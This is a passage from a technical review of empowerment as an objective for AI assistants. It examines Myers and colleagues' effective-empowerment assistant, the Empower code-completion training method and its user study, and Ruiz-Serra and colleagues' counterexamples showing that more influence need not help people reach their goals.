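The assistant's reward is this difference, computed for the future that occurs. When the person turns left on the clear floor and reaches the stove, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848. When she turns left and ends at the sink, it is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322. Individual rewards vary widely, but their average equals the mutual information, 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531.

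A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant to earn more of this reward over time. Changing the assistant also changes the futures that follow the person's actions, so the program alternates between collecting new episodes, updating the networks and updating the assistant. A variant that gave no weight to future rewards did far worse, which makes sense because moving an obstacle often helps only several steps later. The assistant has to see the person's actions, but it never receives her goal or a list of possible goals.

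### A guarantee about unknown rewards

Myers and colleagues also ask whether a person with more effective empowerment gets more of what she wants. Their theorem states that, when γ is close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here J is the person's average long-run reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, over all the goals she might have, and e is about 2.718. E is her effective empowerment, measured in natural units of about 1.44 bits each. β describes how reliably she picks good actions. She chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its expected long-run reward, so at β = 0 she acts at random and at a high β she nearly always picks the best action. The theorem can be rearranged to give a minimum for J. With β = 10, one unit of effective empowerment guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27. With β = 100 the minimum is only 0.027, so the guarantee is weaker for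 more competent people.

Real people break all of the theorem's assumptions. It assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, but people want some outcomes, such as dinner, more than others, such as a kitchen fire. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions of goals would need a correction term. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached, and its proof treats the distant future as independent of the person's current state. Irreversible events such as death, a broken heirloom or a missed deadline violate this. Finally, the person must follow the formula for β, with a fixed goal and accurate expectations about what the assistant will do. The paper's introduction gives reasons to doubt this, since people act against their stated goals, do not always know them, and change their minds.

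The first of these failures seems the most serious. Ji and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, later proved that when some states matter more than others, influence can be arbitrarily large while its benefit is close to zero. Even with evenly spread rewards, more influence need not mean more benefit. In one example, an agent can reliably reach either of two places from one starting state. From another, it can aim for three places but often lands in the wrong one. Empowerment is higher in the first state, but an agent that is about to learn its goal does better in the second.

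The proof also has a problem. Its first step is that an action can carry information about the distant future only by revealing what the person wants. Its second is that someone who follows the β formula reveals at most (β/e)² units of information if all her options are worth between 0 and 1. The proof then multiplies this limit by the square of her expected reward. This can only lower the limit, and the earlier steps do not justify it. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other 0, she knows which is which, and β = 1. She picks the good one 73% of the time. An observer who thinks either option is equally likely to be the good one learns 0.111 units from her choice, but the multiplied limit is only 0.072. The weaker limit of (β/e)², or 0.135, does hold. For a single choice like this one, the weaker limit shrinks as the gap between the best and worst options narrows. High effective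 empowerment therefore still means that she has choices that matter to her, but it does not establish how much reward she gets.

### Blocks and kitchens

The first experiment extends Du and colleagues' gridworld, in which an assistant moves blocks out of the way of a simulated person. Myers and colleagues kept the version with 2 blocks and added versions with 5, 7 and 10. They compared their assistant with Du and colleagues' method, goal inference that had access to a model of the world, a method that infers the person's reward from her behaviour, and an assistant that acts at random. With 2 blocks, the new assistant learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' but ended up with similar rewards. In the harder versions it did much better, while Du and colleagues' did worse than the random assistant. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

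The second experiment uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by preparing dishes. The assistant sees the game as images. Its partner is again a program, this one trained to imitate recorded play. The table gives the average reward, with the margin of error where reported.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
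|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

The new assistant scored highest in all three kitchens, beating the random assistant by 21%, 40% and 32%. The random assistant is the more informative comparison because the other two methods mostly matched it or did worse. Du and colleagues' method scored less than a tenth as much as the random assistant in the Cramped Room, which suggests that it got in the cook's way. Beating these two methods is therefore weaker evidence than the large gaps imply. The comparison also lacks an assistant trained on the game's actual points, which would show how much room for improvement remained.

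In the Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot. Filling another pot that was nearly full would have produced a dish sooner. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the cook's lead, since adding to the cook's pot makes the cook's choice matter more.

Neither experiment involved real people, as the researchers acknowledge. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that work in this area usually pairs one assistant with one simulated person.

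### Counting choices instead

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, had proposed a simpler objective. Their assistant maximises the choice available to another agent, the leader, measured in one of three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of that future state. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, and takes the least computation.

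None of these subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the leader's action is known. In the kitchen example, the person is equally likely to end up at the stove or the sink both before and after the assistant clears the floor. Entropic choice is therefore 1 bit in both cases, so an assistant that maximised it would have no reason to clear the floor. Immediate choice is also 1 bit in both cases. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that entropic choice equals the mutual information when nothing in the world is random. To stop the assistant from raising the entropy by acting erratically, they calculate it with the assistant's own actions already known.

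They tested the idea on small grids with a leader program that had learned to fetch an apple. In one grid, the assistant had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the leader. It did so only when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later rewards. Du and colleagues' method opened the door with a horizon of 3 steps, but not with 1 or 12. In the other grid, the apple was in a dead end that the leader could reach without help. With a short horizon and a high weight on later rewards, the assistant stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the dead end offers little choice. The corridor example in the previous section predicts this failure. A long horizon with a high weight on later rewards solved both grids, but the designers could tell which settings worked only because they knew where the apple was.

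Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice in two larger games. In one, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. With a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55.3% of its maximum and its reward averaged 94.3%. With a random partner, the figures were 19.1% and 4.0%. An assistant trained only on the leader's choice eventually helped about as much as one trained on the apples. In the other game, three assistants trained on the leader's choice protected the leader from pursuers better than assistants that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the leader's choice gives feedback at every step, whereas being caught is rare. They aimed to learn from observation alone, but in these two games they calculated the reward directly from the leader's decision rule. Myers and colleagues did not include this method in their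 comparisons, so it is unclear which objective works better in practice.

### The person who never varies

Effective empowerment leaves out the maximum over behaviours. One advantage is that the assistant gets no credit for futures the person never pursues. If she never climbs on the roof, a ladder would raise her empowerment but not her effective empowerment.

However, a person who always acts the same way scores zero, like the owner who always put the lever up, and here the assistant's help depends on that score. Clearing the floor raises the mutual information by 0.50 bits if she turns left half of the time, by 0.11 bits if she does so 95% of the time, and by nothing if she always does. In that last case, the assistant has no reason to clear the floor, even though she would reach the stove far more often if it did. It also has no reason to leave the door to the sink unlocked, and it might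 never notice that she had lost that option, because she never tried to use it.

The problem is smaller when one assistant serves many people, as with the series of lever users, or one person whose goals change and are hidden from the networks. It is not smaller when the assistant serves one person with a fixed goal. This may be why the method can work with a simulated person who always heads for a goal, provided that the goal changes between episodes.

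A person who wavers between two clear paths scores a full bit, more than a person who knows where she is going. An assistant that can influence the situations a person ends up in therefore has some incentive to bring her to places where she hesitates. Neither experiment tested for this.

The objection about goals with few options also remains. Myers and colleagues observe that having a child leaves a family with far fewer choices of holiday, but that nobody would want an assistant to stop people from having children for that reason. A later paper on coding, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), uses predictability instead, by having the assistant write the predictable parts of the code so that the programmer does not have to.

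## A coding assistant that leaves the decisions to the programmer

Code-completion tools suggest text while a programmer types, which she can accept or ignore. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, addresses a common fault in these tools, where a suggestion starts well but goes on to do something the programmer never wanted. She accepts the whole block and then has to spend time repairing the wrong part. Training the tool on expert code does not fix this, because the unwanted code is often realistic but solves a different problem. Asking her what she wants would interrupt her. The researchers therefore trained an assistant to stop where the predictable text ends.

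The reasoning rests on effective empowerment, the influence that shows up in what a person actually does. Boilerplate, the routine code that nearly every program of its kind contains, is predictable, so a programmer's typing it carries little information about how the program will turn out. Deciding what the program should do carries much more. The kitchen assistant had no reason to help a person who never varied what she did, but here low influence is the reason to help. The assistant takes over the routine typing so that the programmer sooner reaches a point where her choices matter.

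### From a finished program to a training example

The method uses a language model, a program that estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the likelihood of a whole stretch of text. The procedure, which the researchers call Empower, has five steps:

1. Cut a finished program at a random point, and treat the text before the cut as what the programmer has typed so far.
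2. Have a language model read that text and give the probability of each token that follows in the finished program.
3. Go through those tokens in order, adding up −log₂ p, where p is the probability of each token.
4. Stop at the first token that takes the total above a threshold, and keep everything before it.
5. Train the assistant to produce the kept text, and then stop, when it sees the text before the cut.

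A threshold of 0.32 means that the kept text has a likelihood of at least 2^−0.32, or about 80%.

For example, the finished program might contain this function:

```
def average(scores):
    if len(scores) == 0:
        return 0
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The second and third lines deal with an empty list, which has no average. The programmer has to decide what the function does then. It could return zero, return a special value that means "no answer", or stop with an error. If the cut falls just after "if len(", the scores might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

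| Next piece of text | Probability given the text before it | Likelihood of the whole stretch | Total score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `scores)` | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.029 |
| `== 0:` | 0.94 | 0.921 | 0.118 |
| `return` | 0.90 | 0.829 | 0.270 |
| `0` | 0.45 | 0.373 | 1.422 |

With a threshold of 0.32, the training example ends after "return". The assistant learns to complete the check for an empty list and leave the return value to the programmer.

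This training requires no record of which suggestions people accepted. The assistant learns to produce text that was in the finished program, and Ellis and colleagues assume that a programmer would accept what she went on to write anyway. In their experiments, however, a language model wrote the training programs. The data were 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, each with one attempted solution by Google's Gemma-3-27B-it. The researchers kept the incorrect solutions too.

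The scoring model was the assistant before training. It was given the code so far but not the problem statement. A programmer who knows exactly what she is building has little uncertainty about her next line, so if the scoring model had the same information, it could predict almost all of the code, and the assistant would write it all. Without the problem statement, choices that depend on the task remain hard to predict.

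### What the upper bound covers

The connection to empowerment is a short inequality. Ellis and colleagues take the definition of effective empowerment from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and set γ to 0, so that only the programmer's next action counts. That action is her next token:

I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token | later text) ≤ H(next token)

All the quantities here are conditioned on the text so far. The subtracted term cannot be negative, so a token's influence cannot exceed its entropy, and a token that is easy to guess has little influence. A token that is hard to guess may still have little influence if it has little effect on anything that matters.

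Nobody knows the programmer's true probabilities, so the method uses the language model's probabilities instead, and it uses the score of the one token she wrote in place of the entropy, which is an average over all the tokens she might have written. The first approximation is fairly harmless if she wrote the programs. Averaged over many programs, scores from the wrong probabilities can be too high but not too low, so the bound still holds on average.

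The second approximation is a bigger problem. Suppose nine programmers in ten write "return 0" for an empty list, one in ten returns the special value, and the language model predicts these proportions. The entropy of the choice is 0.469 bits, above the threshold of 0.32, so a method that calculated the entropy would stop before the choice. But the score of a single token is 0.152 bits if the programmer wrote "0" and 3.322 bits if she wrote the special value. When the text is cut just before the choice, the training example therefore includes "0" but leaves out the special value. The assistant sees many examples that continue with "0" and none that continue with the alternative.

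The inequality also covers only one token, but the procedure adds up the scores of several. This is legitimate if the whole stretch counts as one action, but then the total can cross the threshold where there is no choice to make. If every token has a probability of 98%, a threshold of 0.32 ends the stretch after ten tokens, although the eleventh is as predictable as the others.

The bound is exact in the formal model of the task. The model has no way to delete text, so the later text always contains the token, and knowing the later text removes all doubt about the token. The subtracted term is therefore zero, and the influence equals the entropy. This result depends on using the program's text as the outcome variable. Naming a variable "total" instead of "result" changes the text but not what the program does. If only the program's behaviour counted, the name would have no influence and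 the bound would be far too high.

The procedure also never estimates how much influence the programmer has after the suggestion, so it doesn't check that the assistant hands over at a point where her choices matter. But the assistant avoids the fault of the spacecraft co-pilot that hovered to keep its pilot's options open. It will write the last few lines of a program if they are predictable, even though finishing a program leaves fewer options than starting one.

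### The simulated programmer

The first test used 554 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark updated regularly so that models are less likely to have seen its problems in training. A language model simulated the programmer. In each round it read a suggestion, wrote out its reasoning, accepted or rejected the suggestion, and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. It had at most 50 rounds and could not change earlier code. The assistants were three smaller models, one from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The threshold was 0.32.

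Ellis and colleagues compared their method with the same assistants without training, with and without a cap on the length of suggestions. They also compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trained the assistant to reproduce a stretch of the finished program regardless of how predictable that stretch was. One version of fine-tuning always used the next 20 tokens. The table gives the share of problems for which the final program passed every test. The last column shows the best alternative in each row.

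| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Supervised, 20 tokens | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

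Empower came first in every row, although its lead over the best alternative in the fourth row is about one standard error. It also came first on a measure that accounts for the programmer's effort by multiplying the credit for a correct program by 0.999 once for every ten tokens she read and once for every two she wrote. A correct program that took 400 tokens of reading and 200 of writing scores 0.87.

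The October 2025 abstract reports that Empower raised the simulated programmer's success by 192% on average over a supervised baseline, but the published results do not produce that average. Measured against the 20-token version, the mean gain is about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and about 98% with the larger Llama. Only the small Llama assistant paired with the larger Llama programmer comes close, at 191%. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, omits the figure. Overall, success roughly doubled compared with a weak baseline and rose by between 10% and 151% compared with the best alternative.

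Two features of the design make even these gains hard to interpret. First, the model that played the programmer also wrote the training programs, so the Empower and supervised assistants had practised on the style of the programmer they later helped, while the untrained assistants had not. Second, there was no condition in which the programmer worked alone. The programmer was a much larger model than its assistants and might have solved more problems without them. In that case, part of Empower's lead would come from getting in the way less often.

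### Eighteen people

Eighteen people then used two assistants in an editor. Each person received one of two Python problems at random, either simulating a player who walks around a grid with lava squares or simulating a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked on the problem for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with one assistant and 15 with the other, starting over each time. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

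Both assistants were versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| People who would most enjoy using it | 14 | 4 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
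| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 78% preferred Empower (p = 0.015). That p-value corresponds to a one-sided test, which checks only for a preference in Empower's favor. A two-sided test gives about 0.03, which is still reasonable evidence of a preference. The difference in relevance is small enough to be chance (p = 0.24). With Empower, the acceptance rate was 31% higher and there were 38% fewer suggestions. The reported p-value for acceptance, 0.0002, is about what a test gives if it treats all 9,700 or so suggestions as independent. Since only 18 people received those suggestions, the true uncertainty is larger.

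Although Empower's acceptance rate was higher, people accepted fewer of its suggestions, about 17 each compared with about 21 from the untrained model, and the accepted suggestions were shorter. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and about 16% of what they accepted from the untrained model. GitHub's *The road to better completions* warns that a heavy focus on acceptance rates can reward many short, simple suggestions, and the company now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. On the same assumption about length, that count would favour the untrained model, at roughly 1,430 characters per person compared with 570 for Empower. This is not necessarily a fault, since Empower is meant to leave more of the writing to the programmer, but acceptance alone cannot show which assistant helped more.

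The results also don't show that influence is what people liked. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a commercial completion tool that learns from which suggestions its users accept and reject. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and making no suggestion scores 0, so a suggestion raises the expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures are close to Empower's, though the tools, users and baselines all differ. People may respond in much the same way to an assistant that makes no suggestion when it is unsure. Empower's advantage is that it needs only existing text, while Cursor could draw on more than 400 million requests a day.

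Ellis and colleagues do not report how many people solved their problem, or how fast. The setting was also narrow, since the starter code already included the functions that read the input, which are typical boilerplate. People also behaved very differently from the simulated programmer. When Gemma played that role, it accepted 67% of the Llama assistant's suggestions. It was instructed to accept anything that helped and did not introduce a bug, whereas people saw a new suggestion every few seconds.

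Users' preferences are also weak evidence of how much influence they have, because users can like being led. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), conversations that could disempower the user received a higher share of positive ratings than usual.

### Unusual names and common defaults

The method uses the likelihood of text under a language model to estimate influence, and the estimate can be too high or too low. For example, a new variable can have hundreds of sensible names, so each is improbable, and the assistant tends to stop and leave the programmer to type one, even though the choice hardly matters. Typing a name takes a few seconds at most, but the time adds up if the assistant stops at every one.

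*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlighting parts of suggested code helps programmers find errors. Thirty programmers worked with completions from Codex, an OpenAI model. Highlighting the tokens that the model considered least likely was no more useful than highlighting nothing. In one example, the highlight fell on a correct function name and missed a 1 that should have been −1. Highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit helped people finish faster and make more targeted changes. The predictions of likely edits were unusually good because they came from edits that nine other people had made to the same completions. Still, the result suggests that likely edits could be a better signal than token probability for where a coding assistant should stop.

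The opposite error seems more serious. When most programmers make a choice the same way, the assistant can predict it and makes it for everybody. In the example function, a school that uses "return 0" would record an average of zero for a class that never sat the exam. The programmer can reject the suggestion, but she first has to notice that it contains a decision. She is most likely to miss the mistake when the common answer is usually right.

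The threshold determines how often this happens. The user study used a threshold of 4, which was far more permissive than the one in the simulations and keeps any stretch with a likelihood above 1 in 16. In the example function, the total score after "return 0" is only 1.42 bits, so the training example would include the value and run on into the next line. Even a choice between eight equally likely options, at 3 bits, could end up in the assistant's part. The assistant that people preferred therefore did not stop at every real decision. They may have liked it because its suggestions were shorter and less frequent than the alternative's.

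Predictability also depends on who is typing. A loop that reads a file line by line is routine for an experienced programmer, but a student may still be learning from writing it. The language model gives the loop the same score in both cases. If the assistant wrote it for them, the experienced programmer would save some time and the student would lose practice. With γ at 0, the calculation leaves out any effect on what the student can do later.

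The study could not detect such an effect because each person coded for at most 55 minutes, all on one problem, and nobody measured skill before or after. A study of influence over a longer period would have to follow programmers for months and then test what they can still build without the assistant.

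## A board of useless switches: when more influence does not help people reach their goals

The coding assistant worked without any record of what the programmer wanted. A bolder version of the same idea is that an AI system hardly needs to know people's values, which are hard to describe and change over the years. Whatever a person hopes to do in the distant future, it helps her to be alive, healthy, well informed and rich. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite it as a reason to measure power. An AI system that plans far enough ahead could therefore help her by increasing her power and leaving her to decide how to use it. It would even have a reason to let her control the system, since that also gives her more options.

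### Spending options

One reply is that people want some things for their own sake. An assistant that only increased people's options would advise them against spending $100 on a dinner with friends, because keeping the money leaves more options open. People who always followed this advice would reach old age with many options they had never used.

A defender can answer that empowerment only has to stand in for her long-term goals, and that the AI system can learn her short-term wants by watching what she enjoys. But somebody then has to decide where the short term ends. A short horizon repeats the mistake of the co-pilot that hovered, and a very long one leads back to endless saving. Some wishes that use up options are also long-term, such as the wish to have children or take a monastic vow.

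People also care less about the distant future than about the present. Suppose she values a benefit a year from now at 95% of the same benefit today. If she saves the $100 for 30 years at 3% above inflation, it grows to $243. That sum is worth only $52 to her now, so she is better off having the dinner. An AI system that weighed all years equally would count the $243 in full. Power is a good substitute for a person's goals only if she gives distant years almost as much weight as the current year.

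Finally, people care about each other. A mother may want to hand the family business to her son, and a voter may want nobody to hold too much power, herself included. An AI system that increased only the influence of the person it served would work against either wish. It could increase everybody's influence instead, but it would need a rule for adding up the influence of people whose aims conflict.

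Another difficulty is that the AI system could increase her power by earning money for her or by persuading her to care about nothing except money. Both might leave her equally powerful next year, and empowerment does not distinguish between them.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that more influence does not always help people pursue the goals they have, although all of these replies accept that it does. Their proof compares empowerment with a measure that starts from goals.

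### The chance of getting what you want

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear connection to the ability to attain goals. They describe a goal as a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the lamp is on. A person's goal-attainment capability for that goal, C, is 1 if the world is already in one of those states. Otherwise it is

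C = γ × (average of C over the states that could come next)

and it is zero if events come to an end with the goal unmet. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so C is the probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, with a deduction for each step of delay. If she has an 80% chance of reaching the stove in exactly three steps and no chance after that, and γ is 0.9, her capability for that goal is 0.8 × 0.9³, or 0.58.

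The AI system does not guess which goal she has. It goes through a list of possible goals, uses a model of how a person with each goal would behave, and calculates how often that behaviour succeeds. Individual power then combines the results:

I = log₂ (sum over all goals of C^ζ)

Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of individual power. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters. When ζ = 1, someone with a 50% chance of attaining whichever of four goals they choose has 1 bit, the same as someone who can attain either of two goals for certain. When ζ = 2, the person with four goals has 0 bits and the person with two still has 1. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1 because they think a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between coin tosses, and they suggest 2.

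Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. For example, adding a goal that a person cannot reach must not change her power, and her power over two unrelated parts of life must be the sum of her power over each. Several formulas for capability meet the requirements, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

The calculation includes a model of the person, so it can account for her mistakes. Suppose an assistant offers her a menu with exactly one option she wants. She chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β = 2, the right option has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. She gets the right one 60% of the time with six options, but only 7% of the time with 100. Empowerment still rises from 2.58 to 6.64 bits, because it is calculated as if she never made mistakes. Individual power with ζ = 2 is highest at six options,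 close to the 6.4 given by Heitzig and Potham's general formula, (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). The model is crude, since a real person can search a long menu or find her way through headings, but it correctly shows that a menu can have too many options to use.

### What the course of events reveals

To connect this measure with empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues introduce goal revelation. They imagine an observer who knows the possible goals and at first considers them equally likely. The observer then watches the course of events, which is the whole sequence of states that follows. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the course of events, or the average number of bits the observer learns about her goal. With N goals, it cannot exceed log₂ N.

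With the stiff-latched door, for example, waiting leaves the door shut and pushing opens it half of the time. A person who wants it shut waits, and a person who wants it open pushes. If the door opens, which happens a quarter of the time, the observer knows her goal and has learned 1 bit. If it stays shut, the odds are two to one that she wanted it shut, and the observer has learned 0.082 bits. The observer learns 0.311 bits on average.

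Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the following always holds:

floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

For the door, the four values are 0.189, 0.311, 0.311 and 0.322 bits. Directed information here measures how much the person's actual behaviour influences events, averaged over the goals she might have. Empowerment is the closed-loop version, computed over the whole course of events.

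The last inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum over all possible behaviours, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them. Someone who is equally likely to want the door open or shut waits half of the time, and this mixture of waiting and pushing falls slightly short of the maximum.

The middle inequality holds because the world responds to her actions and not to her goal, so events can reveal no more about her goal than her actions convey. The standard proof of this limit assumes that an observer who knows her actions can learn nothing more about her goal from events, and this fails if she reacts to what she sees. For example, she might hope for heads or for tails when a coin is tossed, and nod if she gets it. The coin alone reveals nothing about her hope, but an observer who knows that she nodded can work it out by looking at the coin. Directed information avoids the problem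 because it leaves out the influence of events on her actions. It exceeds goal revelation only when her behaviour has some randomness that her goal does not explain. At the door each goal always leads to one particular action, so the two are equal.

The first inequality is based on an observer who guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal came true. At the door, this guess is right for everyone who wanted it shut and for half of those who wanted it open, or 75% of the time on average. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts an upper limit on the uncertainty of an observer who is right that often. With N goals and an error rate of e, the remaining uncertainty is at most the entropy of an event with probability e, plus e × log₂(N − 1). For the door that is 0.811 bits, so the observer must have learned at least 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits.

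This floor rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N when she can attain each goal with certainty. It holds only if no course of events satisfies two goals at once, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count a goal as attained only if it is the first on the list to come true. They also derive a floor that doesn't need this restriction and that a company could estimate from usage logs.

Individual power can be larger than empowerment, so it is not the first link. At the door, individual power is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits, when ζ = 1. Heitzig and Potham prove that this pattern holds in general for a perfectly rational person who acts once, if every outcome is a possible goal and ζ = 1.

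Anyone who can reliably reach many goals must therefore also have a lot of empowerment. An assistant that maximises empowerment would need the reverse to be true, that anyone with a lot of empowerment can reliably reach many goals, but two examples refute this. Claude, a language model, did the derivations under the direction of one of the researchers, and other AI systems checked them, but the examples are simple enough to check by hand.

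### Seven switches and four doors

In the first example, a person stands in a hallway with four doors. Each leads to a room that she might want to be in, and she stays in whichever room she enters. A board on the wall has seven switches that affect nothing except their own positions. The assistant can either make the doors work and freeze the switches, or make the switches work and lock the doors. She has three moves, and on each she can try a door, flip a switch or wait.

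When the switches work, each move has eight distinguishable results, since she can flip any one of the seven switches or change nothing. Three moves allow 8³ = 512 courses of events, so empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. When the doors work, she can enter one of four rooms on the first, second or third move, or stay in the hallway throughout. That makes 13 courses of events, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits.

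| What works | Empowerment | Directed information | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching her goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| The doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

An assistant that maximised her empowerment would lock the doors. Even two switches would be enough to cause this, since they allow 27 courses of events. The board also scores higher if only the final state counts, as in the 2005 definition, with 6 bits against 2.32 for the doors.

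The problem gets worse over a longer horizon. Over 30 moves, the board scores 90 bits and the doors score 6.92. This is a difficulty for the argument that power serves almost any goal over a long enough horizon. That argument is about general-purpose power, such as money and health, while channel capacity counts any difference a person can make to the world. Even for the doors, 1.70 of the 3.70 bits come from control over whether and when she enters a room, and none of her four goals depends on that.

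This failure occurs only when the assistant has to choose between the two kinds of influence. If it could make both the doors and the switches work, empowerment would be higher than with either alone, so the assistant would do both. Real designers face such choices because screen space and working hours are limited. A phone app with a hundred colour settings and no easy way to cancel a subscription is a similar case.

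Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply this example to the whole line of research, but it is less of a problem for effective empowerment, which Myers and colleagues' assistant maximises. A person who wants to enter one of the rooms keeps trying her door. If the doors are locked, her actions have no effect and her effective empowerment is zero. If they work, it is 2 bits, provided that her goal varies from one occasion to the next. An assistant that learned from her behaviour would therefore open the doors. The problem returns if she gives up on the doors and starts playing with the switches, because her effective empowerment could then rise to as much as 9 bits.

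### A machine that gives everyone the wrong drink

The second example concerns two goals and an interface that swaps them. A drinks machine might have a tea button and a coffee button, and deliver the right drink 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. An observer who sees a drink knows which button the person pressed and therefore what she wanted, but learns nothing if no drink appears. Goal revelation is therefore 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 bits.

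Now somebody rewires the machine so that the tea button gives coffee and the coffee button gives tea. The observer, who knows about the wiring, learns just as much about her goal, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But her chance of getting the drink she wanted falls from 90% to zero, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to zero.

The swap leaves every purely informational measure unchanged, including empowerment, because mutual information depends only on how well an observer can tell the cases apart. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any rearrangement of any number of goals. No function of goal revelation can therefore guarantee that people get anything they want, and an assistant that maximised goal revelation would have no reason to prefer the machine that works.

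How serious this fault is depends on whether people adapt. Like the owner of the reversed lever, most people would learn to press the other button after one or two wrong drinks, and the chance of success would return to 90%. The zero comes from assuming that the person keeps pressing the button that matches her wish.

This assumption is reasonable for a first visit, for a machine whose wiring changes faster than people can learn it, and for a machine with too many outcomes to learn. Nobody could type on a keyboard that scrambled each keystroke with a secret code, even though it can carry as much information as an ordinary keyboard. Empowerment measures what a perfectly informed user could do. Goal-attainment capability measures what a particular kind of user would do, which is closer to what matters to her, but it is only as accurate as the model of how she behaves.

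Another remedy is to use people's confusion as a signal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that Reddy, Levine and Dragan noticed the same problem with interfaces in 2022, when they pointed out that shuffling the keys at random leaves the information from commands to results unchanged. Their solution was to also reward the interface when a user's commands depend reliably on her situation, assuming that people give more erratic commands through a confusing interface. This needs no list of goals, but it fails if someone is consistently wrong, like the customer who always presses the tea button.

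### How often the measures disagree

Both examples are artificial, so it matters how often the measures disagree in environments that weren't designed to separate them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person chooses one of eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome is a possible goal, and she always takes the action that makes her goal most likely.

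The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they must. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Within an environment, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between empowerment and goal revelation averaged 0.751, which means the two measures put about 88% of pairs of states in the same order. For empowerment and the floor, it was 0.581, or about 79% of pairs.

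The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, so in these worlds an assistant that maximised empowerment would pick the state with the most goal revelation more often than not. Goal revelation and the floor had the same top state in 41.8%. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree only 2% of the time, so the coin flip that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use for comparison is too high a baseline. The disagreements were also mostly small. The state with the most goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment, and the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

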